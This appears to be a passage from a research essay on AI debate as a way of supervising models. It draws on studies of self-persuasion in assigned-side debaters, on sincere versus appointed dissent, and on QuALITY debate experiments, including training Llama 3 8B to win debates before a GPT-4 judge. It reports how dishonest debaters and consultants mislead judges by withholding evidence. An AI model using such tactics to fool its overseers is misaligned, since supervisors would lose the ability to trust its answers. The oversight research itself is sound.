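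A later suggestion is to sample two unrelated claims and have each debater defend one and attack the other. Alice might defend 704 as the answer to the letters problem and attack Bob's solution to a geometry problem, while Bob defends that solution and attacks Alice's answer. Each has something to attack even if they would have given the same answers to both problems.

This brings back a form of assignment. If both claims are true, each debater has to argue against a true claim, and one may win only because its claim is easier to explain. If Alice's answer were 128, Bob would have a reason to look for the missing letter, but he might miss it for the same reason Alice did.

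### What different base models would add

Rules can make two copies of a model say different things, but they can't give one copy knowledge that the other lacks. A model with different training might have that knowledge. Suppose two debaters each answer 80% of questions correctly. Both are wrong on 20% of questions if they always fail on the same ones, but on only 4% if their errors are independent. Real pairs probably fall somewhere in between, since even models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

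Existing comparisons between mixed groups of models and copies of one model are inconclusive. In Yao and colleagues' discussions without a judge, a Qwen and a Llama scored 65.8% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 66.6% for two Qwens. Two Qwens and a Llama scored 73.0%, compared with 72.1% for three Qwens. Qian found that under hostile instructions, pairs of models from different developers leaned towards disagreement in 44% of replies, compared with 12% for two copies of the same model. But the mixed pairs changed their answers in 4.8% of turns, hardly more than the copies' 4.1%. Qian suspects that giving models different information or tools would matter more than mixing developers, but leaves this to future work.

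A better test would keep the rules and judge the same, and compare pairs made of two copies of one model with pairs made of different base models that are equally accurate on their own. Otherwise a mixed pair might do better because one member is stronger. Researchers would count how often both debaters start with the same wrong answer. When only one is wrong, they would check whether the other identifies the flaw and whether the judge then reaches the right verdict. They would repeat these measurements during training, because training could make either kind of pair less varied. If mixed pairs share fewer errors but find no more flaws, different base models would give the judge more answers to choose from but not better opposition.

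## What arguing an assigned side does to the person arguing

People assigned to argue opposite sides tend to end up believing their own side a little more than before, whereas copies of one model tend to end up agreeing with each other. The effect on people complicates the dispute over switch-side debate, because both camps treated a debater's role and convictions as separate. Murphy thought it wrong to argue in public against one's convictions, while Day thought it could be a duty. Whether debating makes people reason better is a different question, and the evidence on it comes mostly from schools.

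### Beliefs before and after a tournament debate

The best evidence on how arguing an assigned side affects belief comes from real debating competitions. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) reports experiments at four international tournaments, two held in person in 2019 and two online in 2020 and 2021. The 473 debaters came from 58 countries and had, on average, more than two years of debating experience.

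At these tournaments, the organisers announce a motion, such as "this house regrets the EU's introduction of freedom of movement", and randomly assign two pairs of debaters to propose it and two to oppose it. The debaters get 15 minutes to prepare, without looking anything up, and then debate for about an hour. Politicians and lawyers often argue for what they already believe, so it's hard to tell whether arguing affected their beliefs. Because the tournaments assign sides at random, a consistent difference in belief between proposers and opposers must come from the assignment.

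The researchers surveyed the debaters at the start of the tournament, again after the 15 minutes of preparation, and again after the debate but before the results. They measured three things:

- **Factual beliefs.** Debaters estimated the chance that a statement was true. For the motion on free movement, one statement was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. This would suit the proposers.
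- **Confidence.** Debaters estimated the chance that the proposing side would win most of the debates on the same motion in other rooms. Leaving out their own room separated the strength of the case from their own skill.
- **Attitudes.** Debaters divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and one that suited one side, such as a group campaigning for free movement.

For the first two measures, debaters had a better chance of winning a prize if they answered accurately. A debater who gave a probability of r% won with a chance of 1 − (R − r/100)², where R is 1 if the statement turned out true and 0 if it didn't. Someone who thinks a statement is 60% likely to be true has a 76% chance of the prize if they report 60%, but only a 72% chance if they exaggerate to 80%.

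Before the debaters knew their sides, future proposers and opposers held the same factual beliefs on average. The table shows how far apart the two groups were afterwards. The confidence figures come from the online tournaments, because the researchers didn't measure confidence after the in-person debates.

| Gap between proposers and opposers | After preparing | After debating |
|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
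| Confidence | 6.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Attitudes (nine-step scale) | 0.10 steps | 0.20 steps |

The gap in attitudes after preparation could be due to chance. The other five gaps are too large for that, but they are still modest. Each figure is the distance between the two sides, so a typical debater moved about half that far. If people without a side would give a statement a 50% probability, proposers would give it about 53.5% and opposers about 46.5%.

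An hour of hearing the other side didn't undo the shift. The debaters had evidently listened, since they could think of 3.5 arguments for the opposing side on average after the debate, up from 2.8 before it. But no change in the gap between the two sides was statistically detectable between the two surveys, although the researchers could easily have missed a narrowing of less than half. The next day, after the debaters had taken part in at least one debate on another topic, the gap in factual beliefs was still 80% of its size right after the original debate.

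Political disagreement, by contrast, narrowed after the debates. Before debating, debaters whose politics fitted the proposing side were 4.6 points more inclined to believe facts that favoured it, and afterwards only 1.4 points more. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that debating kept reinforcing debaters' belief in their assigned side, which for many went against their own politics. Both estimates are imprecise, so part of the fall may be due to chance.

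The gap in factual beliefs was smaller among more experienced debaters, at about 4 points compared with 10 among the less experienced, but the gap in confidence was much the same in both groups. Raising the prize from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. The tournaments' adjudicators, who are usually experienced debaters themselves, predicted a gap in factual beliefs of 10.5 points at the online tournaments, where the actual gap was 7.8. Debaters therefore seem to be aware of this effect in others but still show it themselves.

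The effect also varied widely by topic. On a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, the shift in factual beliefs was more than three times the average. On a motion about seizing empty homes during a housing shortage, the estimated shift was about as large as the average but in the opposite direction. An experiment on a single topic could easily have found a huge effect or an apparent reversal.

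### The older laboratory evidence

In 1954, Irving Janis and Bert King published an early experiment in which people argued for positions that researchers had assigned them. *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player* (Greenwald, 1969) reviewed the work that followed. The results were mixed, but the most recent experiments had found that people were more likely to accept arguments they presented themselves than arguments they only heard or read, and that the resulting change in opinion lasted longer.

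Later laboratory experiments put people into mock trials, wage negotiations and sales. Schwardmann and colleagues collected seven of these and found effects ranging from 0.11 to 1.52 standard deviations, with an average of 0.87. The three measures in their own tournament study averaged 0.18, about a fifth as much. This comparison understates the tournament effect because the weak result for charities pulls the average down. The shift in factual beliefs alone was 0.26 standard deviations, or 30% of the laboratory average.

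Still, the laboratory figures are probably too high. Journals are more likely to publish large effects, and researchers tend to choose topics where they expect to find them. Schwardmann and colleagues know of only one exact replication of any of these studies. It repeated a mock trial that Babcock and colleagues ran in 1995 and found an effect about half as large as the original.

### Why an assigned side might change a belief

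**Biased search.** A debater told to oppose free movement looks for arguments against it and so finds more of those. If the debater then judges the question by the arguments that come to mind, without allowing for the lopsided search, the case against free movement will look stronger than it is. At the tournaments, debaters finished preparation with almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance explains 44% of the shift in confidence but only 14% of the shift in factual beliefs. These estimates are rough because they assume that nothing else affects both the arguments people find and what they believe. The lower figure for facts makes sense, since thinking of reasons to restrict migration is little help in working out how people answered a survey.

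Greenwald's experiment shows that an assignment also changes how people judge arguments someone else supplied. Fifty students at Ohio State University said whether they thought college should provide a general education or specialised training for a career. Greenwald told each of them to expect to write an essay for one side, chosen arbitrarily, and then asked them to judge ten arguments as valid or invalid. Another 48 students judged the same arguments without expecting to write anything. A score of +10 means a student sided with specialised training on every argument, and −10 means the reverse.

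| | Students who preferred specialised training | Students who preferred general education | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected to defend their own view | 4.1 | −3.9 | 8.0 |
| Expected to write nothing | 2.0 | −3.4 | 5.4 |
| Expected to argue against their own view | 1.7 | 0.0 | 1.7 |

Students normally favoured arguments for what they already thought, but those who expected to argue the opposite treated both sides almost evenly. Their final opinions also depended on the assignment, even though nobody wrote an essay. On a 20-point scale, opinions averaged 12.0 for students assigned to specialised training and 9.4 for those assigned to general education.

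Greenwald concluded that this explanation, usually called "biased scanning", is wrong for people who argue against their own view, because they become less biased. This can be reconciled with the lopsided lists of arguments at the tournaments if an assignment pushes everyone towards the assigned side by a similar amount. Someone opposed to that side would end up near the middle, while someone who already agreed with it would move further from the middle. Greenwald's evidence for the effect on people who already agree is weaker, since the difference between 8.0 and 5.4 could be chance. Greenwald also thought the open-mindedness might disappear on familiar issues, where people already have their rebuttals ready.

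In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students do a boring task and then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell someone else it was enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, the students paid $1 rated the task 1.8 points higher than students who weren't paid to say anything. Those paid $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher. The theory of cognitive dissonance holds that people feel uncomfortable when they say something they don't believe without a good reason, and that they relieve the discomfort by starting to believe it. The students paid $20 had a good reason, so they had less need to change their minds.

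The theory also predicts that people who choose to argue against their own view will change their minds more than people who are told to. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis and Sleegers, 2024) tested this with 4,898 participants at 39 laboratories. Students who wrote an essay in favour of higher tuition fees changed their attitudes more than students who wrote about a neutral topic, but those told to write it changed as much as those given a choice. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers thought the effect of writing the essay still tended to support the theory's core idea, while Vaidis stressed the failure to find any effect of choice.

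Dissonance doesn't explain the tournament results well either. The debaters didn't choose their sides, so they had an excellent excuse for whatever they said, and their beliefs shifted before they had said anything to the judges. An older experiment, *Role playing, issue importance, and attitude change*, tested dissonance against rival theories and also found little support for it.

People who argue an assigned side may not change their minds at all, and may only give answers that make them look consistent or please the researcher (self-presentation). Many older experiments can't rule this out because they didn't pay participants for accuracy. A related problem is that participants may assume the researcher had a good reason for assigning them that side.

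Tournament debaters know that the draw is random. They had money at stake, and the researchers asked different factual questions in the surveys before and after each debate, so debaters couldn't repeat an earlier answer. Only 19% guessed roughly what the study was about, and the effect was no smaller when they were excluded. Self-presentation therefore probably accounts for little of the shift in these debates, even if it inflated earlier results.

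People may also deceive themselves because believing a claim makes it easier to persuade others of it. In the blog post *Persuasion and self persuasion* (2020), Schwardmann and van der Weele describe a laboratory experiment in which people became more confident about their own test scores when they learned they could earn money by persuading others they had done well. Raising people's confidence also made them more persuasive. At the tournaments, debaters whose earlier beliefs matched their assigned side got slightly higher marks, but this result is weak enough that it could be due to chance.

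### Does debating improve reasoning?

Defenders of school and college debate often cite a 1999 meta-analysis by Mike Allen and colleagues, which pooled 17 studies of whether training in communication improves critical thinking. The training included classes in public speaking and argumentation, as well as forensics, the American name for competitive speech and debate. The correlation between training and critical thinking was 0.18 in studies that tested the same students over time and 0.20 in studies that compared trained students with others. By the usual conversion, that is roughly 0.4 standard deviations. Allen later wrote in *Diversity in United States forensics* that forensics produced larger improvements than classes in public speaking or argumentation.

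Allen and colleagues also describe the result as a 44% increase in critical thinking ability. That figure comes from a way of displaying correlations that presents 0.18 as the difference between success rates of 41% and 59%. The second rate is 44% higher than the first, but this does not mean that test scores rose by 44%.

Able students are more likely to join a debate team, so comparing debaters with other students can make existing ability look like an effect of debating. Testing the same students before and after they debate avoids that problem, but students who choose to debate might have improved faster anyway. The two kinds of study gave similar results, which suggests that existing ability isn't the whole explanation, but the results could still reflect faster improvement that would have happened without debating.

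Schueler and Larned, in *Interscholastic Policy Debate Promotes Critical Thinking and College-going*, use better data. They had ten years of records on 3,515 students who debated at some point in Boston's public schools, and compared each student's test scores in years with and without debate. Reading scores were 0.13 standard deviations higher in the debate years, about two-thirds of what a ninth-grader normally learns in a year. In Education Next's *Resolved*, they add that students who had been in the bottom quarter for reading gained 0.24 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for the best readers. The gain was 0.10 on questions about understanding and analysing a passage and 0.06 on questions about grammar, vocabulary and punctuation.

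A student's lasting talents can't explain these gains, because the student has them in years with and without debate. But students might join the team just as they become keener on school. Schueler and Larned reply that a keener student should improve in maths too, and the debaters' maths scores hardly changed. This is a good argument against a general change in motivation, but it doesn't rule out that a student had just become interested in politics and started reading more.

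Their figures for later schooling are more doubtful. About 80% of debaters finished high school within five years, compared with 68% of similar students at schools that had no debate team, and 53% went on to college, compared with 41%. The students at the other schools hadn't turned debate down, which makes them a fairer comparison than classmates who had. But every debater had volunteered, and some of the students at the other schools would have turned debate down if offered it. Schueler and Larned accept that this could explain some or all of the difference.

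None of these studies isolates the effect of switching sides. The Boston students debated one topic all year, and the study compared debating with not debating. Allen and colleagues compared kinds of training. Schwardmann and colleagues' debaters changed sides from one motion to the next, but never argued both sides of the same motion. Greenwald's study comes closest, because its students differed only in which side they expected to argue, but none expected to argue both.

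Greenwald's result gives some support to Day's hope that arguing against a belief will make people less dogmatic. It also suggests that students may become more dogmatic in the rounds where they defend what they already believe. Over a season of debating one resolution, the two effects might cancel out, or the most recent round might matter most. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### When the role becomes a belief

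Roosevelt feared that arguing an assigned side would leave students with no convictions. The tournaments suggest that it can also give them small new convictions in favor of whichever side they are assigned. This undermines the usual distinction between a devil's advocate, who only plays a part, and a dissenter, who means it, because a debater is already slightly sincere after 15 minutes of preparation. Tirole's advocates, who needed no view on energy when the government hired them, may also soon acquire one.

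Murphy wanted a speaker's conviction to serve as evidence, but a belief acquired this way can't, because it gives a listener no information. A debater who sounds convinced may really be convinced, but would have become slightly more convinced of the opposite if the draw had assigned the other side. Sincerity is therefore a poor test of whether an opponent's objections are worth hearing, and a judge does better to examine the objections.

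Self-persuasion also makes people less accurate. In the online tournaments, adjudicators answered the same questions as the debaters and had a 69.3% chance of winning the prize, compared with about 65.5% for the debaters. Some of that difference may come from the adjudicators' greater experience. But answering 50% to every question would have given a 75% chance, so both groups were overconfident. Being assigned a side probably added to the debaters' overconfidence but didn't cause most of it.

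An overconfident advocate can still be useful to a judge who hears an equally overconfident one on the other side. Overconfidence is more dangerous when the advocate later helps make the decision, or when the two sides have to settle. Babcock and colleagues found that people in a mock trial disagreed more about a fair settlement when they learned their side before reading the case than when they learned it afterwards. Anyone who wants an advocate's own opinion should therefore ask for it before assigning the side.

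## Does assigned dissent make a group think as real dissent does?

Advocates may come to believe some of what they argue, but their listeners can still treat it as a performance. A listener might carefully examine an objection from someone who really disagrees but dismiss it when an appointed critic makes it in the same words. An appointed critic could therefore find a real flaw and still fail to persuade the judge.

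The Catholic Church created the role of devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against each candidate for sainthood. The advocate might claim, for example, that all the candidate's miracles were fraudulent. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth recounts this history in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) and doubts that the role can replace a dissenter who believes the objection and raises it without being asked.

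One good reason for listeners to treat real and assigned dissent differently is that an unprompted objection is itself evidence of a flaw. Suppose one solution in five has a serious flaw, and a reader who is free to stay quiet objects to 90% of the flawed solutions and 10% of the sound ones. An objection from this reader raises the chance of a serious flaw from 20% to 69%, even before the reader explains it. An objection from a critic who has to object to every solution leaves the chance at 20%. The difference matters much less once the listener can check whether the objection is right.

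In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth argues that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. Callard, in *The Devil’s Advocate’s Advocate*, recalls persuading a class to ban devil's advocacy for the rest of the year by arguing that it undermines the trust conversation depends on. Callard didn't believe this and was playing devil's advocate, apparently without the class knowing. So an insincere argument can persuade people who think it is sincere.

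### The same script, with and without an appointment

Nemeth and three graduate students at Berkeley began testing this in 1998 and published two studies in 2001. In the earlier study, they seated people in groups of four, separated by partitions, and had them discuss a personal injury case by computer. Each participant chose one of eight levels of compensation for pain and suffering, from under $75,000 to over $525,000. Pretests had shown that people would favour a low award, and everyone chose less than $150,000.

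The other members' messages were in fact pre-programmed. Two of them always agreed with the participant. The third, person B, either agreed too or argued for a high award. When B disagreed, some participants believed this was B's real opinion, and others believed the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B made the same arguments in both cases.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted these, separated people's own ideas from paraphrases of what they had read, and recorded whether each person had considered both sides. People who had faced a sincere dissenter produced the most ideas of their own and considered both sides evenly. Those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting the low award they already favoured.

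Group members may just have been unsure what the advocate really thought. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested this in groups that discussed a management problem for eight rounds. An accomplice of the researchers typed the same scripted objections in every group that had a dissenter. The accomplice was a sincere dissenter in some groups and a devil's advocate in others, where the advocate's own view was either unknown to the group, known to oppose the script, or known to match it. Afterwards, participants proposed as many solutions as they could, and the researchers scored the number and quality.

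Only the sincere dissenter led people to produce more solutions, and more creative ones. The three kinds of advocate did equally badly, even the one everybody knew believed the script. That advocate held the same view as the sincere dissenter and expressed it in the same words, so doubt about the advocate's beliefs can't explain the difference.

Nemeth's explanation is that an appointed advocate doesn't show the courage of someone who stands up to a majority. Another possibility is that volunteering an objection shows how strongly a person holds a view. Someone who objects unasked must think the matter is worth the trouble, whereas an appointed advocate would have spoken anyway. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, but in both, the listener responds to why the person spoke as well as to what the person believes.

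This casts doubt on one of Nemeth's own examples of authentic dissent. The Church abolished the office of devil's advocate in 1983 and later invited Christopher Hitchens, who had called Mother Teresa a fraud, to argue against making her a saint. Nemeth suspects that his dissent led to better scrutiny, though the Church decided that his argument was irrelevant. But Hitchens was invited to argue a position he was known to hold, which is close to the condition that failed in the experiment. Either an invitation matters less outside the laboratory, or Hitchens improved the scrutiny less than Nemeth supposes.

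### Groups that really disagree

Groups that favour an option tend to look for information that supports it. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) studied what would counteract this tendency, using 201 employees and managers in groups of three. They varied whether a group's members preferred different options before the discussion (real dissent) and whether the group used a devil's advocate (assigned dissent).

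Real differences of opinion did more than the devil's advocate to prevent a one-sided search for evidence. Confidence was an important part of the explanation. This fits Nemeth's account, since a group sure of its choice has little reason to look for evidence against it, and a colleague who sincerely prefers something else is probably more unsettling than one assigned to disagree.

This experiment is more realistic than Nemeth's, but its result is harder to explain. A member who really prefers another option may already have good arguments for it, while an advocate in a unanimous group has to build a case that nobody present accepts. The sincere dissenters may have done better because their colleagues took them more seriously, because they argued better, or both.

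Neither of Nemeth's tasks had a correct answer, so they can't show that sincere dissent leads to better decisions. Later work on real disagreement supports that claim. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues had 135 groups of three choose among four candidates for a job. The task was a "hidden profile", in which a group can identify the best candidate only by combining what its members know. Groups whose members started out preferring different candidates chose better than groups whose members all started out preferring the same inferior one. The study compared groups that disagreed with groups that agreed, not with groups that had an appointed advocate.

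### The case for appointing someone anyway

A group that already agrees has no sincere dissenter, so its choice is often between an appointed devil's advocate and no opposition. The older evidence favours the advocate. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), a 1990 meta-analysis by Charles Schwenk found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who weren't. In *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk also conclude from earlier research that devil's advocacy works better than taking an expert's advice with no conflict built in. They conclude the same about dialectical inquiry, in which the critic must also offer an alternative.

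These findings are compatible with Nemeth's, because an advocate can be worse than a sincere dissenter and still better than no dissenter at all. The studies also measure different things, and a group can choose well without many original thoughts, or list creative solutions and still pick the wrong one. For AI debate, Schwenk's comparison is arguably more relevant, since an expert who advises without opposition is much like a consultant. A devil's advocate who only criticises resembles a debate protocol in which a critic challenges a proposed solution, while dialectical inquiry is closer to giving two debaters opposite answers.

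Appointing an advocate also partly protects the person who objects, since colleagues can blame the role. However, in Popular Science's *Does playing devil's advocate do more harm than good?*, a researcher named Jamieson describes appointed advocates who often apologised and later overcompensated towards the people they had criticised. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) suggests giving the job to an AI, because constantly playing the antagonist strains a person's working relationships.

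Nemeth accepts that some exercises come close to authentic dissent. In the example in Behavioral Scientist, people spend several days writing pages about why a decision is wrong and then answer questions about them. However, the benefit Nemeth describes is to the writer's own thinking. That is a reason to have decision-makers write the criticism themselves, but it doesn't help a judge who relies on criticism written by someone else.

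### AI advocates in human groups

An AI can argue against a group without risking relationships with colleagues, and several teams have tested one as a devil's advocate. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), 120 small groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group saw a statistical model's prediction before its discussion. In most groups, GPT-3.5 then argued against either that prediction or the majority's first opinion. It either posted three short criticisms at the start or joined in throughout, replying whenever someone defended the view it was assigned to oppose.

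Only one of the four versions, which argued against the statistical model throughout the discussion, detectably raised accuracy. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269). Because four versions were tested and the interval nearly includes zero, this gain could easily be luck. Arguing against the majority, as a devil's advocate traditionally does, had no detectable effect, though only 40 groups had this kind of advocate.

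The setting also suited a critic that always objects. The statistical model was right in 62.5% of cases for three types of defendant and 37.5% for the fourth. Each group saw two defendants of each type, so the model was wrong, and the critic right, about 44% of the time. A critic that always objects to a more accurate proposer will be right less often. The participants didn't notice that the critic helped. Those in the most accurate condition gave the lowest ratings to their own performance and teamwork, so how people feel about an advocate is a poor guide to whether it helps.

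Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. They gave 138 groups of three a hidden-profile task about hiring a professor. In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 joined the chat when it rated stepping in as useful. It could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or argue for another candidate when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. It wasn't told which candidate was best. The correct candidate was chosen by 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) without GPT-5, compared with 26 of 46 (56.5%) when it wrote to the whole group and the same number when it wrote to each member privately.

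The devil's advocate may explain little of the improvement. Nearly everyone also received a summary, and the experiment didn't test the three kinds of message separately. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with the AI were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the improvement may come from persuading one remaining member after the other two had already chosen the best candidate. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports an experiment with 281 groups on a similar task, in which a GPT-4o facilitator got groups to share more information but didn't significantly improve their decisions.

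These experiments don't compare an AI advocate with a sincere human dissenter. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, where they disguised human dissent as the AI's. They formed 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", gave the junior reasons to prefer a riskier option, and let the seniors decide the junior's bonus. In half the groups, an AI raised counterarguments of its own. In the rest, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own opinion without the seniors' knowledge.

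Juniors were more satisfied when the AI only made its own counterarguments, and one said this meant not being the only person who stood out. When the AI relayed their views, they watched the seniors disregard their arguments, and their sense of safety in the group was 1.4 points lower on a seven-point scale than with no AI. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. Only about a dozen juniors used the relay, and the seniors may have been dismissing a machine rather than an appointed critic. Still, a group member's sincere argument lost weight when it seemed to come from a source with no stake in the decision. Neither kind of AI changed the outcome much, and about 80% of decisions went the seniors' way.

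In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) tried the reverse, letting assigned dissent appear sincere. Their 905 participants worked in groups of three without being told that some teammates were AIs, and they correctly identified an AI only 31% of the time. Some of the AIs had instructions to be contrarian. People grouped with one other person and a contrarian AI felt 0.67 standard deviations less safe than people in all-human groups, and their discussions were 0.86 standard deviations worse. But when the task was to rank supplies for survival in the cold, which has an expert solution, they improved their own rankings by 0.88 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups did.

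That was the only clear gain in individual performance across three tasks. The AI's knowledge of survival might explain the gain, although supportive AIs presumably had the same knowledge and produced no clear gain. The result fits Nemeth's view that opposition stimulates thought when listeners believe it is sincere. But none of Yan's groups knew the opposition was assigned, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit would have disappeared if they had known.

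### A judge who knows the critic is paid to object

Nemeth's bolstering effect would be a problem for debate if human judges showed it. Suppose a judge is inclined to accept 128 as the answer to the letters problem, and a critic points out a flaw at letter 9. The judge might assume the critic would have objected to any answer, and think of more reasons why 128 is right. The critic would then get no reward for finding a real flaw.

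The risk is probably smaller than in Nemeth's groups. Listeners can't check the right award for pain and suffering, but anyone can list the possible orders of a small pile of letters and see whether the count is too low. Nemeth also kept the arguments identical to isolate how listeners respond to the person making them, whereas debate training is meant to improve the arguments. Experiments with a fixed script can't show whether an appointed critic searches harder or finds more real flaws than a volunteer. AI judges may not share the human reaction, since some have erred in the opposite direction by summarising a critic's view instead of checking it.

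Not telling the judge how the critic is rewarded might get the critic a fairer hearing, but it would create a different error. In the earlier example, an objection from a reader who was free to stay quiet raised the chance of a serious flaw to 69%. A judge who mistook a critic that always objects for such a reader would start from 69% every time, when the true chance was still 20%, and would reject many sound solutions.

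## How well do models argue for answers they were given?

A model may argue badly for an answer it would never have picked, and if it does, a fair hearing will be of little use to it. Most of the evidence on this comes from experiments in which two debaters argue about a short story that the judge can't see.

### The hidden story

The questions come from a reading-comprehension test called QuALITY. Arnesen, Rein and Michael's *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* prints part of a debate about why a family in a science-fiction story is travelling together. One answer is that they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and the other is that they hope to make money. Each debater is given one answer to defend and can read the whole story. The judge sees only the question, the two answers and the debaters' speeches, with each quotation marked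 to show whether it appears in the story.

Researchers use only the test's hard questions, which most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but got right with unlimited time. The false answer is the one that careful readers thought most likely to mislead.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used stories averaging 27,700 characters and let each debater quote up to 250 characters per turn, so the judge saw at most about 1.8% of a story in each round. Before the speeches began, judges gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct in 91% of debates. They were practically guessing, so almost everything they knew at the end came from the debaters.

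When answers are assigned, the two debaters have to disagree, and one of them has to defend a wrong answer. Here, that debater can usually see the evidence against its answer. Michael and colleagues noticed that the dishonest debater often took longer to write a speech, so they showed the judge neither speech until both were ready.

Hiding the story from the judge imitates a future in which AI systems know things that their supervisors don't. But the judge in these experiments lacks only the text, and may reason as well as the debaters or better. In the letters problem, the judge has all the information and the difficulty is in the counting. Debaters can't prove how many typing orders are possible by quoting a passage, as they can when the question is what a character said. Arnesen and colleagues acknowledge that a gap in access to a text may be a poor stand-in for a gap in reasoning ability.

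### Early results with people and models

In the first experiments on these questions, two studies from 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues let judges read the story for a short time and gave them one or two rounds of arguments. The arguments didn't make the judges more accurate.

Michael and colleagues hid the story completely from the judges, let them question the debaters, and continued each debate until the judge chose to stop. Their 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy with assigned answers, and the debates were about a third shorter. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the team added consultancy partway through the project.

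The mistakes suggested that greater skill would make debate more reliable and consultancy less reliable. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a more skilled debater should do less often. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after consultancy, the consultant had kept the relevant evidence from the judge, which a more skilled consultant should do more often. When GPT-4 took the debaters' place, the two methods did equally well. Michael and colleagues thought that GPT-4 might not yet be good enough at arguing or deceiving for an opponent to matter.

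Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this prediction in 2024. They made the debaters more persuasive by using stronger models, and by having a model write up to 32 versions of a speech and keeping the best. According to Arnesen and colleagues, both human and AI judges became more accurate as the debaters improved, and debate beat consultancy by a growing margin, but the trend was unclear among the strongest debaters. The AI judge also agreed with the most persuasive consultants more than 90% of the time, so part of debate's advantage came from how easily a lone consultant could fool that judge.

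### Training one model to argue both sides

Choosing the best of 32 speeches leaves the model itself unchanged. Arnesen and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to win debates before a version of GPT-4 Turbo. They first trained the judge on human verdicts, because the standard version was overconfident and agreed with a consultant 72% of the time, when the consultant was right only half the time. The debater learned like this:

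1. The model imitates transcripts of debates between people and between copies of GPT-4.
2. For each question, the researchers pick one answer for the model to defend, while a copy of the model defends the other.
3. The model writes two versions of its opening speech and, after each of them, two versions of its second speech. This produces four debates.
4. The judge reports how confident it is in the model's answer at the end of each debate. A second speech scores the confidence from its own debate, and an opening scores the average of the two debates that follow from it.
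5. Training makes the model more likely to write the higher-scoring version in each pair.
6. The process repeats with the answers swapped.

Each side of a question produces three pairs of speeches, so 1,252 questions produced 7,512 pairs in each of two rounds of training. Direct preference optimization usually records only which of two responses is better, but Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. If two versions of a speech score r₁ and r₂, training aims for a preference of σ(7(r₁ − r₂)) for the first, where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Scores of 0.70 and 0.50 give a preference of 80%, while scores of 0.52 and 0.50 give 53%. The model therefore learns more from pairs in which one speech moved the judge much more than the other.

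The researchers don't need to know which answer is true, because both speeches in a pair defend the same answer. But practice can improve the case for either answer, as with switch-side debaters, and the judge benefits only if practice improves the honest side more.

In this experiment, training the model to debate made the judge slightly more accurate. Before training, the model won 31% of its debates against versions of itself from other stages of training, and afterward it won 67%. On 433 new questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with two copies of the fully trained debater than with two copies of the untrained one, a gain very unlikely to be due to chance. An earlier attempt to train Claude for debates with one speech per side had produced no significant improvement.

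Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three kinds of consultancy. In the single version, the judge hears one consultant, who is right half the time. In the ensembled version, the judge separately scores one consultant for each answer, and the researchers combine the scores. In the double version, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together, but neither consultant has seen the other's. The table shows the judge's accuracy, averaged over all stages of training. The last two columns divide the questions by which answer the debater model chose to defend before this training.

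| | All questions | Model picked the right answer | Model picked the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Judges were 9 points more accurate with debate than with single consultancy, but 7 of those points did not depend on the debaters answering each other. Hearing a case for each answer added 4 points, and reading the two cases side by side added another 3. Rebuttals seem to add very little, since judges were just as accurate when each debater gave only one speech and could not reply. In these experiments, assigning the sides helped mainly by ensuring that somebody argued for each answer.

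The last column gives better support for assigning answers to debaters. The model picked the wrong answer on about a third of the questions. If both debaters had chosen freely, they might both have defended that answer. Because one copy had to defend the correct answer, the judge was still right about two-thirds of the time. A model can evidently find useful evidence for a true answer that it doesn't favour. The judge was a much stronger model than the debaters, though, so it may have drawn better conclusions from the quotations than they did.

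### Evidence or style?

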